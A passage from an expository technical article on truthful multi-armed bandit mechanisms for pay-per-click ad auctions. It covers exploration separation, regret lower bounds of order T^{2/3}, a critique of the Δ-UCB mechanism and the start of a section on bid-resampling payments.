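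In the example with A and B, round 1 is influential because, if A bids 0.75, B wins round 1 and B's click entry there determines who wins round 2, so both agents are influenced. The bids determine who wins this influential round, so the rule is not exploration-separated.

An allocation rule is scale-free if multiplying all bids by the same positive number does not change the allocation. For two agents, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove that a deterministic, non-degenerate, scale-free allocation rule has a payment rule that makes it normalised and truthful for every click realisation if and only if the allocation rule is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated. A mechanism is normalised if an agent's payment falls to zero as her bid does. The theorem applies whether the auctioneer wants welfare, revenue or anything else, because it concerns only which allocation rules truthful payments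 can support.

To see why truthfulness requires exploration separation, suppose that a truthful mechanism lets bids affect an influential round $t$. Then at some bids $a$ and $b$, one agent wins round $t$ and her click entry there determines who wins a later round $t'$. Call this agent B and the other A, and choose a case with the earliest possible $t'$. Let $\rho$ and $\rho'$ be the two click realisations, which differ only in B's entry for round $t$, with A winning round $t'$ under $\rho'$ but not under $\rho$. Nothing before the end of round $t'$ can depend on A's entry for that round or on later clicks, so the proof can assume that A's entry for round $t'$ is a click and that nobody gets a click afterwards.

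If B still bids $b$, A can win round $t$ by raising her bid to some $a^+ > a$. The rule is scale-free, so with two agents only the ratio of the bids matters. Bids affect round $t$, so A wins it at some ratio, which must be higher than $a/b$ by pointwise monotonicity. When A bids $a^+$, the auctioneer does not show B in round $t$, so it cannot distinguish $\rho$ from $\rho'$ and must charge A the same under both.

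The correct payments differ, however, because they depend on how many clicks A would get at each bid $x$ up to $a^+$. At each of these bids, A gets the same clicks before round $t'$ under both realisations, because $t'$ is the earliest round that a flip of this kind can change. Any bid that wins her round $t'$ under $\rho$ also wins it under $\rho'$. Otherwise, some bid $x$ would win the round under $\rho$ but not under $\rho'$. If $x$ is below $a$, she would lose the round under $\rho$ by raising her bid from $x$ to $a$. If $x$ is above $a$, she would lose it under $\rho'$ by raising her bid from $a$ to $x$. Pointwise monotonicity rules out both. At bids near $a$ she gets strictly more clicks under $\rho'$, so her correct payment is lower under $\rho'$, and the auctioneer does not know which payment to charge. In the two-round example, $t$ is round 1, $t'$ is round 2, $a$ is 0.75, $a^+$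 is 3, and the two payments are 1.5 and 2.

The converse is easier to prove. If a rule is exploration-separated, the same agents win the influential rounds regardless of the bids, so the auctioneer has seen every click that could affect a choice and can rerun the rule with any lower bid for A. By pointwise monotonicity, A would win only rounds that she also won with her actual bid, so the auctioneer has seen every click she would get at the lower bid and can compute her payment.

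### The theorem for any number of agents

With more agents, exploration separation is still sufficient for truthful payments but no longer necessary. To compute A's payment, the auctioneer needs to know only how many clicks A would have received at lower bids, so it does not matter if an unseen click would have moved a later round from one of A's rivals to another.

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins therefore define a weaker property, called weak separation. For given bids and clicks, a round is secured from an agent if she cannot change who wins it by raising her bid. An allocation rule is weakly separated if every round that is influential for given bids and clicks is secured, for the same bids and clicks, from each agent it influences. They prove that a deterministic, non-degenerate allocation rule has payments that make it normalised and truthful for every click realisation if and only if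 it is pointwise monotone and weakly separated. This theorem holds for any number of agents and does not assume that the rule is scale-free.

The proof of necessity is nearly the same as for two agents. For sufficiency, suppose the auctioneer wants to know how many clicks A would have received at a lower bid $x$. It reruns the rule with that bid and assumes a click whenever it needs a click entry it has not seen. It needs such entries only for rounds that A won with her actual bid and would have lost at $x$. If one of these entries could affect A's later rounds, A would be an influenced agent, and weak separation would prevent her from winning that round by raising her bid from $x$. But she won it by bidding more than $x$, so the entry cannot affect her later rounds and the assumed click does not change her click count.

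With two agents and a scale-free rule, weak separation and exploration separation are equivalent. If flipping a click changes who gets a later round, that round passes from one agent to the other, so the click influences both. Weak separation then requires the influential round to be secured from both agents, meaning that raising either bid doesn't change its winner. A scale-free rule depends only on the ratio of the two bids, and any ratio can be reached by raising one of them, so the winner of the influential round is the same for all bids.

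With four agents, even a scale-free rule can be weakly separated without being exploration-separated. Suppose the higher bidder of A and D wins round 1. B wins round 2 if A won round 1 and received a click, and otherwise C wins it. Round 1 is influential and its winner depends on bids, so the rule is not exploration-separated. But round 1 influences only B and C, whose bids do not affect who wins it, so the rule is weakly separated. The mechanism is truthful if A and D each pay the other's bid per click and B and C pay nothing. Truthfulness alone therefore does not require exploration to ignore all bids.

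The assumption of non-degeneracy is also necessary for the structural results to hold for all bids. Suppose the higher of two bidders wins both rounds, but if they tie, the first agent wins round 1 and wins round 2 only if she gets a click in round 1. If each agent pays her rival's bid per click, nobody gains by lying, even though the click decides who wins round 2 after a tie. According to Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, without the assumption the structural results still hold for almost all bids and the regret bounds are the same.

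### How UCB1 fails the test

UCB1 fails both conditions within five rounds. Suppose a run has 10,000 rounds and a highest permitted bid of 1, B bids 0.8, and A and B each get a click in their first showing, in rounds 1 and 2. The bonus in the index is $\sqrt{8\ln 10{,}000} \approx 8.58$ after one showing and 6.07 after two.

If A bids 0.9, her index in round 3 is 9.48 and B's is 9.38, so A wins. Her bonus then falls, her index drops to at most 6.97, and B wins round 4. If A bids 0.7, her index in round 3 is 9.28, so B wins round 3 and A wins round 4. The higher bid wins A round 3 but makes her lose round 4, so UCB1 is not pointwise monotone. The higher bid can even reduce her total clicks. If A would be clicked if shown in round 4 but not in round 3, and nobody gets a click afterwards, she ends the run with one click if she bids 0.9 and two if she bids 0.7. For that click realisation UCB1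 is not monotone even in total clicks, so no payment rule could make it truthful, even one that used the whole realisation. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins point out the same failure, in which an agent lowers her bid to lose a round without a click and win the next one.

UCB1 also violates weak separation. Suppose A bids 0.7 again and gets a click in round 4. The auctioneer has then shown each agent twice. A's index is 6.77, and B's is 6.87 if she got a click in round 3 and 6.47 otherwise. B's click in round 3 therefore determines who wins round 5, which makes A an influenced agent. A could have taken round 3 from B by bidding 0.9, so the round is not secured from her.

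The failure of weak separation is harder to repair than the failure of monotonicity. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins later designed a deterministic rule, NewCB, that is monotone for every click realisation and has regret of the same order as UCB1's. If the auctioneer could see the whole click realisation, it could compute truthful payments for NewCB and lose almost nothing by requiring truthfulness. The main obstacle is therefore the auctioneer's missing information, not monotonicity. A randomised mechanism can get round this because its payments need to be correct only on average over its random draws.

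Explore-then-commit with a fixed schedule is exploration-separated, because bids have no effect while the auctioneer is learning, and clicks have no effect on later choices once bids count. But the schedule must be fixed in advance. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, consider two refinements that reduce the regret of explore-then-commit to order $\sqrt{T}$ when bids are honest. One drops an agent as soon as the data show her to be inferior. The other explores for about $1/\Delta^2$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is a known gap between the agents. Neither is exploration-separated, because whether an agent looks inferior and the size of the gap both depend on bids as well as clicks.

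The exploration rounds can be spread through the run instead of coming first. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) uses the 2009 definition in a mechanism for choosing among experts who also care about later rounds. It places exploration rounds at random and picks an expert uniformly at random in each. In the other rounds, it uses only data from earlier exploration rounds. Any exploration-separated rule must ignore data from those other rounds, because bids can affect who wins only in rounds whose clicks have no effect on later choices of winner.

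The informational obstacle also occurs outside bandit auctions. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins cite work by Shnayder and others on a network router that decides which data packets to send first. To compute truthful payments, the router may need packet arrival times that it did not observe or lacked the memory to store. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins conjecture that the obstacle extends to a very general class of mechanisms that interact with their environment. They note that establishing it in a new setting requires proving that truthful mechanisms could achieve strictly more if payments could use all the information.

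### The gap for three or more agents

For two agents, the characterisation leads directly to a lower bound on regret of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ for UCB1. The proof relies on exploration separation, which means that bids cannot affect the rounds in which the auctioneer learns. With three or more agents, truthfulness guarantees only weak separation, so the bound does not follow.

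Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins close the gap with an extra assumption, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adapted from voting and social choice theory. IIA requires that, for a fixed click realisation, an agent who changes her bid may gain or lose a round herself but may not move a round from one rival to another. This is trivially true with two agents. The four-agent example violates it, because A can move round 2 from C to B by outbidding D.

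If a deterministic, non-degenerate rule is scale-free, pointwise monotone and satisfies IIA, then weak separation implies exploration separation. Under these assumptions, whether agent $i$ or agent $j$ wins a given round depends only on the ratio of their bids, so each pair of agents has a threshold ratio for each round. Suppose that the rule is weakly separated but that bids affect an influential round $t$, which agent $l$ wins. Then flipping $l$'s click in that round must transfer some later round $t'$ between $l$ and another agent $j$. There is also a third agent $i$ who would win round $t$ if she bid enough.

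With such a high bid from $i$, nobody sees $l$'s click, so round $t'$ must have the same winner under both click realisations, and under IIA that winner can only be $i$. As $i$ raises her bid, she therefore takes round $t'$ from $j$ at some threshold under one realisation and from $l$ at some threshold under the other. These thresholds must be equal. Otherwise, at a bid between them, $l$'s click would determine whether $i$ won round $t'$, making $i$ an influenced agent who could still take round $t$ by bidding more, which weak separation forbids. One threshold is a fixed multiple of $j$'s bid and the other a fixed multiple of $l$'s, so they can be equal only if the ratio of those two bids takes one of finitely many values. But by non-degeneracy the same situation must occur over an interval of bids by $l$, which is a contradiction.

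IIA is a strong assumption for a learning rule. If $i$ raises her bid and takes an early round from $j$, the auctioneer has different data about $j$, which may shift a later round from $j$ to $l$ or from $l$ to $j$. UCB1 satisfies a similar condition in any single round if the other agents' records stay fixed, but IIA applies to the whole run, in which those records change. Explore-then-commit satisfies IIA but has high regret. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins leave open whether any rule with low regret can be both pointwise monotone and IIA.

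A simple reduction to two agents does not remove the need for the assumption. Suppose that a truthful mechanism for three agents had lower regret than the bound for two agents allows. An auctioneer with two real advertisers could add a dummy who never gets a click and run the three-agent mechanism, which would seem to contradict the two-agent bound. But the model requires the auctioneer to show an advertisement in every round, so whenever the mechanism chooses the dummy, the auctioneer must show a real advertiser instead. If bids affect when the mechanism chooses the dummy, they also affect who gets these extra showings, so an agent may gain by lying even though the original mechanism was truthful. The new two-agent mechanism may therefore not be truthful or weakly separated, in which case its low regret does not contradict the bound.

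The reduction would work if the auctioneer could leave a round empty whenever the mechanism picked the dummy. However, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins note that their negative results for two agents do not immediately extend to a model with empty rounds.

The assumption that the rule is scale-free matters less. Without it, a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ still holds when the highest possible value is large enough, but it does not grow with the number of agents. For more than two agents, this result also relies on IIA.

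The 2009 version of the paper presents exploration separation as its main theorem for any number of agents, with IIA among the assumptions. The 2013 revision leads with the two-agent case and lists the removal of IIA as an open question. No later proof seems to have removed it, but some later accounts omit the condition. Nedelec and colleagues, for example, state the regret bound for any number of bidders and any deterministic, scale-free truthful mechanism. For three or more bidders, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins proved the bound only for mechanisms that also satisfy IIA, so a deterministic truthful mechanism that violates IIA might still have lower regret.

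## The cost in regret and a later way round it (2009 to 2017)

An exploration-separated rule learns only from rounds in which it ignores the bids. In the paper that introduced these rules, Babaioff and colleagues also work out how much welfare the restriction costs. They prove that every deterministic exploration-separated rule for $k$ agents has, on some instance, a regret of order at least

$$v_{\max}\,k^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

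where $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of a click. With $v_{\max} = 1$, UCB1's worst case is of order $\sqrt{kT\log T}$. For two agents and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is about 12,600 and UCB1's regret about 5,300. Over 100 million rounds, the figures are about 271,000 and 61,000.

For truthful mechanisms with three or more agents, the bound still depends on the IIA assumption.

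### Why ignoring the bids is expensive

Suppose A and B both have a CTR of 50 per cent, A values a click at 1 and B values it at 0.5. Each showing of B then loses 0.25. The bids reveal this loss, but the rule may not use them to decide whom to explore, and the clicks don't distinguish B from A. If the values are swapped, the rule explores in the same way, but now each showing of A loses 0.25. One of the two must be shown in at least half of $n$ exploration rounds, so in one of the two cases those rounds lose at least $n/8$.

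Now suppose both agents value a click at 1, but one has a CTR of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ and the other $\tfrac12$. Finding the better agent takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ showings. A rule with far fewer exploration rounds will show the wrong agent in a constant fraction of all rounds, losing on the order of $\varepsilon T$. Since $n$ exploration rounds cannot reveal gaps much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, the rule risks losing about $n$ in the first situation and about $T/\sqrt n$ in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which makes both of order $T^{2/3}$.

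The proof for three or more agents uses $2k$ instances. In $k$ of them, all CTRs are $\tfrac12$, and one agent bids $v_{\max}$ while the others bid half as much. In the other $k$, everyone bids $v_{\max}$ and one agent has a CTR of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = (k/T)^{1/3}$. Let $R = \beta k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for a small constant $\beta$. If the rule explores for more than $R$ rounds on average when all CTRs are equal, some agent gets at most a $1/k$ share of those rounds. On the instance where that agent is the high bidder, each exploration round that goes to another agent loses $v_{\max}/4$.

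If the rule explores for at most $R$ rounds, more than half of the agents get no more than $2R/k$ of them on average. When all CTRs and bids are equal, it must also be true of more than half of the agents that the rule shows them with probability at most $4/5$ in more than a sixth of the rounds. At least one agent, $i$, therefore belongs to both groups. Give this agent the CTR of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The bids and the exploration clicks determine every choice, so the rule can react to the change only through the exploration rounds in which it shows $i$. Relative entropy, a measure of how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart, grows by at most $4\varepsilon^2$ with each such round. By a standard inequality, the probability of any choice then changes by at most

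$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon^2\cdot \frac{2R}{k}} \;=\; 2\sqrt{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1/400$ this is 0.1. So in more than a sixth of the rounds, the rule still has a probability of at least 0.1 of failing to show the best agent, and each failure loses $\varepsilon v_{\max}$. The total loss is of order $\varepsilon v_{\max} T = v_{\max}k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

The same $T^{2/3}$ rate appears without incentives. Slivkins sets this as an exercise for the case of two options and an exploration phase that has a fixed length and ignores the rewards. The auction result is more general in one respect, because an exploration-separated rule may react to clicks while exploring, for example by no longer showing an agent whom nobody clicks. Reacting to clicks does not help in the hard instances, where all the CTRs are nearly the same and the differences that cause high regret are in the bids.

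Picking an exploration-separated rule at random does not help either. Babaioff and colleagues show that a deterministic rule of this kind has high regret on average over the $2k$ instances. A random mixture of these rules therefore also has high average regret, so it does badly on at least one instance, even if the individual rules fail on different ones. A randomized mechanism can escape the bound only if it is truthful on average over its own draws but not for each draw.

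### Paying for small gaps when the gap is large

The instances in this proof have gaps that shrink as $T$ grows. When the gap is a fixed number $d$, UCB1's regret is only of order $(k/d)\log T$. Babaioff and colleagues show that an exploration-separated rule cannot come near this without giving up its worst-case guarantee. Suppose its worst-case regret is at most of order $T^{g}$ for some $g < 1$. Then for every fixed gap $d \leq 1/4$ and every $e > 0$, its worst regret on instances with that gap is of order at least

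$$d\,T^{\,2(1-g)-e}.$$

To see why, consider two agents with equal bids whose CTRs differ by $T^{-\lambda/2}$, where $\lambda$ is slightly below $2(1-g)$. Failing to tell them apart would add about $T^{1-\lambda/2}$ to the regret, which is more than $T^g$, so the rule must explore one of them at least about $T^{\lambda}$ times. If that agent instead bids low enough to be worse than the other by $d$, the rule still shows her about $T^\lambda$ times, because it ignores bids while exploring and so can't use them to see that the agents are far apart. Each of those times adds $d$ to the regret.

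The table gives orders of magnitude for a million rounds, leaving out constants, the factor $d$, the small $e$ and the logarithm in UCB1's worst case.

| Rule | Worst-case regret | Regret at a fixed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration-separated, $g = 2/3$ | 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Exploration-separated, $g = 3/4$ | 31,600 | at least 1,000 |
| Exploration-separated, $g = 0.9$ | 251,000 | at least 16 |
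| UCB1 | 1,000 | 14 |

Explore-then-commit can match any of the first three rows, up to logarithmic factors, by showing each agent about $T^{2(1-g)}\log T$ times before committing. A designer can therefore get low regret either at fixed gaps or in the worst case, whereas UCB1 achieves both.

### A mechanism that matches the bound

Babaioff and colleagues describe a simple mechanism whose regret matches the lower bound apart from a logarithmic factor. It works as follows.

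1. Each agent submits a bid $b_i$.
2. The auctioneer shows the agents in turn until each has had $N$ free showings, and counts the clicks $c_i$.
3. It picks the agent with the largest $c_i b_i$ and shows her in every remaining round.
4. For each click in those rounds she pays $\max_{j\neq i} c_j b_j / c_i$. Nobody else pays anything.

Suppose that after 10,000 showings each, A has 1,000 clicks and B has 1,600. A bids 1.00 and B bids 0.50. Their scores are 1,000 and 800, so A wins the rest of the run and pays 0.80 per click.

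An agent's bid does not affect the exploration phase or the click counts. It determines only whether she wins the remaining rounds, which she does if it exceeds a price per click that does not depend on her bid. Bidding her true value is therefore best for the same reason as in a second-price auction. This holds whatever the click counts are, so the mechanism is truthful for every click realisation.

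The best $N$ balances the two kinds of loss. Exploration loses at most $kNv_{\max}$. With very high probability, every measured click rate is within $r = \sqrt{8\log T/N}$ of the truth. If the auctioneer then commits to agent $i$ although $j$ is best, $i$'s score is at least as high as $j$'s, so

$$(\mu_i + r)\,v_i \;\geq\; (\mu_j - r)\,v_j .$$

Rearranging shows that $i$ falls short of $j$ by at most $2rv_{\max}$ per round. The total regret is therefore at most about

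$$v_{\max}\left(kN + 2T\sqrt{\frac{8\log T}{N}}\right).$$

Babaioff and colleagues choose $N = (T/k)^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, which makes both terms of order $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$. Their lemma has a weaker exponent of $2/3$ on the logarithm, but substituting $N$ gives $1/3$. Twice their $N$ would minimise the expression exactly. With two agents and a million rounds, their choice gives each agent about 15,100 showings, which together make up 3 per cent of the run.

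Babaioff and colleagues show that a truthful mechanism can also achieve the $T^{2/3}$ rate without fixed click-through rates, when an adversary fixes the clicks in advance. Regret here compares the mechanism with the best single agent in hindsight. Their mechanism divides the run into phases and gives every agent one free showing at a random time in each phase. In the other rounds it draws an agent at random, favouring those with higher bids and more clicks in their free showings. Its regret is of order $(k\log k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and for every click realisation it is truthful on average over its own random draws. Ordinary bandit algorithms achieve regret of about $\sqrt{kT}$ in this setting, and Babaioff and colleagues leave open whether a truthful mechanism can do better than $T^{2/3}$.

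### Lost revenue instead of lost welfare

Devanur and Kakade independently reached the same rate in 2009, but for an auctioneer who wants revenue. No truthful auction could extract the winner's full value even if all the CTRs were known, so they compared revenue with what a second-price auction with known CTRs would earn, which is $T$ times the second-largest $v_i\mu_i$.

Losses in welfare and revenue can differ greatly on the same run. In the example above, suppose the true CTRs are 10 per cent for A and 16 per cent for B and both bid honestly, so that A is worth 0.10 per round and B 0.08. During the 20,000 exploration rounds, the mechanism loses welfare only when it shows B, which adds up to 200. Advertisers pay nothing in these rounds, so the mechanism loses 0.08 of revenue in each, or 1,600 in total. Afterwards A pays 0.80 per click and is clicked in a tenth of rounds, so the auctioneer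 earns the benchmark of 0.08 per round.

Devanur and Kakade's mechanism is also explore-then-commit, but it lets advertisers change their bids in every round and charges them immediately. After the free phase, it freezes an upper confidence bound on each CTR and uses these bounds as weights in a new second-price auction each round. Using upper bounds instead of averages makes it unlikely that the runner-up's score, which sets the price, is too low. With $n$ advertisers, the free phase lasts about $n^{1/3}T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(nT)}$ rounds, and the revenue loss is at most of that order times the highest bid.

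They prove a matching lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for two bidders and scale-free auctions. The bound holds even if each bidder submits only one bid and pays at the end of the run. Suppose users always click on the first bidder's advertisement, and the second bidder values a click at 1. In one case, the first bidder's value per click and the second bidder's CTR are both $\tfrac12+\delta$; in the other, both are $\tfrac12-\delta$, with $\delta = T^{-1/3}$. The two bidders are equally valuable in each case, so choosing either one loses no welfare. If the auctioneer knew the CTRs, the tie would let it charge the winner her full value. To set that price without knowing the second bidder's CTR, the auctioneer must measure it to within about $\delta$, which requires on the order of $1/\delta^2 = T^{2/3}$ showings.

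Devanur and Kakade consider how often the auctioneer would show the second bidder if the first outbid her by a constant factor. If the answer is $T^{2/3}$ rounds or more, the second bidder could have won those rounds with a bid lower by the same factor. A truthful auction must then charge her correspondingly less than her value, so it loses a constant amount in each of these rounds. If the answer is far fewer rounds, the auctioneer has too few samples to distinguish the two cases. In one of them, the price is then wrong by order $\delta$ throughout the run, which also adds up to $T^{2/3}$. A shorter proof in the same paper, for auctions that charge every round, mistakenly uses the larger expected value as its benchmark instead of the second largest. The stronger theorem does not depend on that proof.

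The stronger theorem also covers auctions that are truthful only with high probability. If an auction fails to be truthful on a set of click realisations with probability $\varepsilon$, for a small enough constant $\varepsilon$, it still loses revenue of order $T^{2/3}$. Devanur and Kakade measure revenue only over the realisations for which the auction is truthful, since it could otherwise make up its losses by charging enormous amounts in the others. Gonen and Pavlov had claimed this weaker form of truthfulness for their welfare-maximising auction, but it would not have improved the rate, at least for revenue.

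The proof technique also shows that free rounds are unavoidable. If advertisers can change their bids between rounds, they might therefore bid only while showings are free. Devanur and Kakade suggest choosing the free rounds at random so that advertisers cannot target them.

They call the extra factor of $T^{1/6}$ in regret over ordinary bandit algorithms the price of truthfulness. At a million rounds, this factor is 10. Later work still uses $T^{2/3}$ as the standard of comparison. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) studies a generalisation of the second-price auction in which the seller must learn about the environment. Its mechanism is only approximately truthful, and it bounds the welfare regret and the separate regrets of the seller and the bidders by $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. The paper cites matching lower bounds for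 simpler settings.

### Ignoring small gaps

Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, report a mechanism that seems to beat these bounds. It is deterministic and truthful for every click realisation, and its reported regret grows only as $\log T$. They wanted to avoid randomised mechanisms because the payments vary greatly from run to run.

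Their mechanism, Δ-UCB, asks the planner for a tolerance $\Delta$. Write $W_i = v_i\mu_i$ for the welfare from showing agent $i$ once, and $W^*$ for the largest of these. The mechanism aims for a low Δ-regret, the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(W^* - W_{i(t)}\right)\mathbf{1}\!\left[W^* - W_{i(t)} \geq \Delta\right].$$

The indicator is 1 if the shortfall is at least $\Delta$ and 0 otherwise, so showing an agent within $\Delta$ of the best counts as no loss.

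Δ-UCB shows all agents in turn, free of charge, for a total of

$$\frac{8k\,v_{\max}^2\log T}{\Delta^2}$$

rounds. It then computes each agent's UCB index $\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{2\log T/n_i}$, commits to the agent with the highest index times bid, and charges her the critical payment for each click. The indices do not influence whom it explores, and when exploration ends every agent has the same bonus. Despite its name, Δ-UCB is therefore explore-then-commit with a different exploration length. It is truthful for the same reason.

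The logarithmic bound follows from that length. Each agent gets $n_i = 8v_{\max}^2\log T/\Delta^2$ showings, which makes her bonus exactly $\Delta/(2v_{\max})$. With probability at least about $1 - 2/T^2$, every measured rate is within its bonus of the true rate. In that case, by the same argument as for UCB1, the chosen agent falls short of the best by at most twice her bonus times her value, which is at most $\Delta$. Only exploration then adds to Δ-regret, and the total is at most about $8kv_{\max}^3\log T/\Delta^2$.

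The table shows what this means for five agents, a highest value of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1.

| | $T = 10^6$ | $T = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rounds in Δ-UCB | 55,300 | 73,700 |
| $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 17,100 | 368,000 |
| Exploration rounds in the 2009 mechanism, including its logarithm | 41,000 | 973,000 |

Δ-UCB explores longer than the 2009 mechanism in a run of a million rounds, but much less in a run of 100 million. In a run of fewer than about 42,600 rounds, it would never finish exploring.

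Δ-UCB's exploration is also wasteful when agents are far apart. If the other four agents are each 0.5 worse than the best, UCB1's regret bound over a million rounds is about 880, because UCB1 soon stops showing them. Δ-UCB shows each of them about 11,050 times, for a total regret of about 22,100.

### Why the lower bounds still hold

The 2009 bounds concern ordinary regret, which counts every shortfall. The two measures agree on instances whose gap is at least $\Delta$, so Δ-UCB's ordinary regret is logarithmic there. By the second bound of Babaioff and colleagues, if its worst-case ordinary regret were of order $T^g$ for any $g$ below 1, its regret at these fixed gaps would have to grow as a power of $T$. Since that regret is only logarithmic, the worst-case ordinary regret must be nearly linear in $T$ when $\Delta$ is fixed.

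An example shows that the ordinary regret of Δ-UCB, as published, is linear in the number of rounds. With the tolerance kept at 0.1, every bonus is 0.05. Advertiser A values a click at 1 and has a CTR of 6 per cent, while advertiser B values a click at 0.2 and has a CTR of 45 per cent. B yields more welfare per round, 0.09 against 0.06. But A's score is $1 \times (0.06+0.05) = 0.11$ and B's is $0.2\times(0.45+0.05) = 0.10$, so the mechanism commits to A. Sampling error in the difference is only about 0.0025, so it would rarely reverse the order. The mechanism then loses 0.03 in each remaining round, none of which counts towards Δ-regret. The total loss is about 29,000 in a million rounds and 3 million in 100 million.

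The bonus causes this error, because multiplying it by the bids favours high bidders. Devanur and Kakade's weights have the same bias, but their exploration phase grows fast enough that the bias disappears in long runs. In Δ-UCB, the number of showings grows only as $\log T$, so the bonus stays at 0.05 however long the run is. Ranking agents by measured click rate times bid would remove the bias without affecting truthfulness. Worst-case regret would still be nearly linear, because two agents with equal bids and a gap of about $\Delta/(4\sqrt{\log T})$ would still be hard to tell apart.

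### When to accept a tolerance

Padmanabhan and colleagues argue that the $T^{2/3}$ bound describes an unrealistic worst case, since the gap between real agents rarely depends on the length of the run. They add that choosing the wrong agent does little harm when the agents are extremely close. The journal version, *Dominant strategy truthful, deterministic multi-armed bandit mechanisms with logarithmic regret* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of two options worth 6.000 and 5.999 per round. A planner is typically indifferent between them, but a mechanism designed for ordinary regret may explore for a very long time to tell them apart.

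The first part of the argument is mistaken about the purpose of a worst-case bound. The planner does not know the gap, and for each length of run some gap is small enough to go undetected but large enough to cause substantial regret. A worst-case bound accounts for this without assuming that gaps shrink as runs get longer. Over a million rounds with five agents, the gap in the proof is about 0.017, which is the difference between CTRs of 50 and 51.7 per cent. The 2017 version also argues that UCB itself has linear regret when the gap is $1/T$. This is wrong, because losing $1/T$ in each of $T$ rounds gives a total regret of at most 1. The journal version corrects the statement to say that the number of times the worse agent is shown could be linear.

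The second part is sound for a planner who is indifferent to small differences. Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits*, make the same case for ordinary bandit problems, where no one has a reason to lie. Their example is restaurant recommendation, where restaurants of similar quality are practically interchangeable but a bad one is worth avoiding. They define a family of regret measures that ignore gaps up to some $\varepsilon$, and Δ-regret is essentially one of them. They also prove that an algorithm with the best possible lenient regret for a given tolerance cannot have logarithmic ordinary regret.

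Merlis and Mannor's results also limit the journal version's claim that any mechanism has Δ-regret of order at least $\log T$. The proof works only if another agent's rate could exceed the best agent's by more than $\Delta$. This is impossible when the best agent's rate is above $1-\Delta$, and for that case Merlis and Mannor give an algorithm whose lenient regret stays below a constant. Advertisements rarely have click rates that high, so the exception matters little for auctions.

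For a planner who cares about the total loss, Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest setting $\Delta = \tau/T$, which keeps the loss after exploration below a chosen total $\tau$. However, this makes the exploration phase $8k\,T^2\log T/\tau^2$ rounds long when $v_{\max}=1$. With five agents and a million rounds, it would fill the whole run unless $\tau$ exceeded about 23,500. The sum of $\tau$ and the exploration rounds is smallest when

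$$\Delta = \left(\frac{16k\log T}{T}\right)^{1/3},$$

and it is then of order $T^{2/3}(k\log T)^{1/3}$, the same as for the mechanism of 2009. The best tolerance on this criterion is about 0.103 for a million rounds and 0.025 for 100 million. A fixed tolerance of 0.1 is therefore reasonable for the shorter run, but for the longer one it saves exploration by accepting a larger possible loss.

Δ-regret is a suitable measure if the planner can tolerate a loss of up to $\Delta$ in every round, or $\Delta T$ in total. It is also safe if the planner knows that the best agent leads by at least $\Delta$, because it then equals ordinary regret. That is hard to know in an auction, because the gap depends on private values as well as click rates, and two advertisers with very different click rates can be almost tied once their values are included.

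Welfare per showing also tends to be small in search advertising. In the example with welfares of 0.10 and 0.08, a tolerance of 0.1 treats the two advertisers as equally good. It would treat an advertisement that nobody clicks the same way, except that its shortfall is exactly 0.1, which is the boundary case. To count the difference between the two advertisers as a loss, the planner would have to lower the tolerance to 0.02. Δ-UCB would then explore for about 553,000 of a million rounds, and advertisers would pay nothing in those exploration rounds.

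## Correct payments from one run by random bid changes (2010 to 2012)

A randomised mechanism avoids the informational obstacle if its payments are correct on average over its own random draws. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins showed in 2010 that one run of the allocation rule is enough to compute such payments. Their method, bid resampling, occasionally lowers a bid at random before the run and uses the result to set the payment. It makes any monotone allocation rule truthful, and the auctioneer only needs to know that the rule is monotone.

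### One sample in place of an integral

Hold the other bids fixed and let $A(z)$ be what an agent receives when she bids $z$. If she bids $b$, her correct payment is

$$b\,A(b) - \int_0^b A(z)\,dz .$$

The auctioneer knows the first term after the run. The integral equals $b$ times the average of $A$ over all bids between 0 and $b$. If the auctioneer draws one bid $y$ uniformly from that range, $b\,A(y)$ equals the integral on average.

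Suppose there is one item, the rival bids 1 and the agent bids 2. Half of the possible values of $y$ are above 1 and would win. If the auctioneer charges her 2 and refunds it whenever a bid of $y$ would have won, she pays 1 on average, as in a second-price auction.

Archer, Papadimitriou, Talwar and Tardos used this idea in 2003. Their procedure runs the rule once on the real bids and once more for each agent, so $k$ agents need $k+1$ runs. Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, skip the extra run for any agent who received nothing, since she owes nothing. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) gives a variant that uses a single random fraction to shrink each agent's report in turn, again with one extra run per agent. Ilya Segal pointed out that two runs are enough if the auctioneer picks one agent at random for the second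 run and scales up her refund to make up for the chance of not being picked.

All these procedures need at least one extra run under the same conditions, but a bandit auctioneer cannot repeat a run. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins call this the "no-simulation" constraint in *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2013).

### Why a lowered bid may have to fall again

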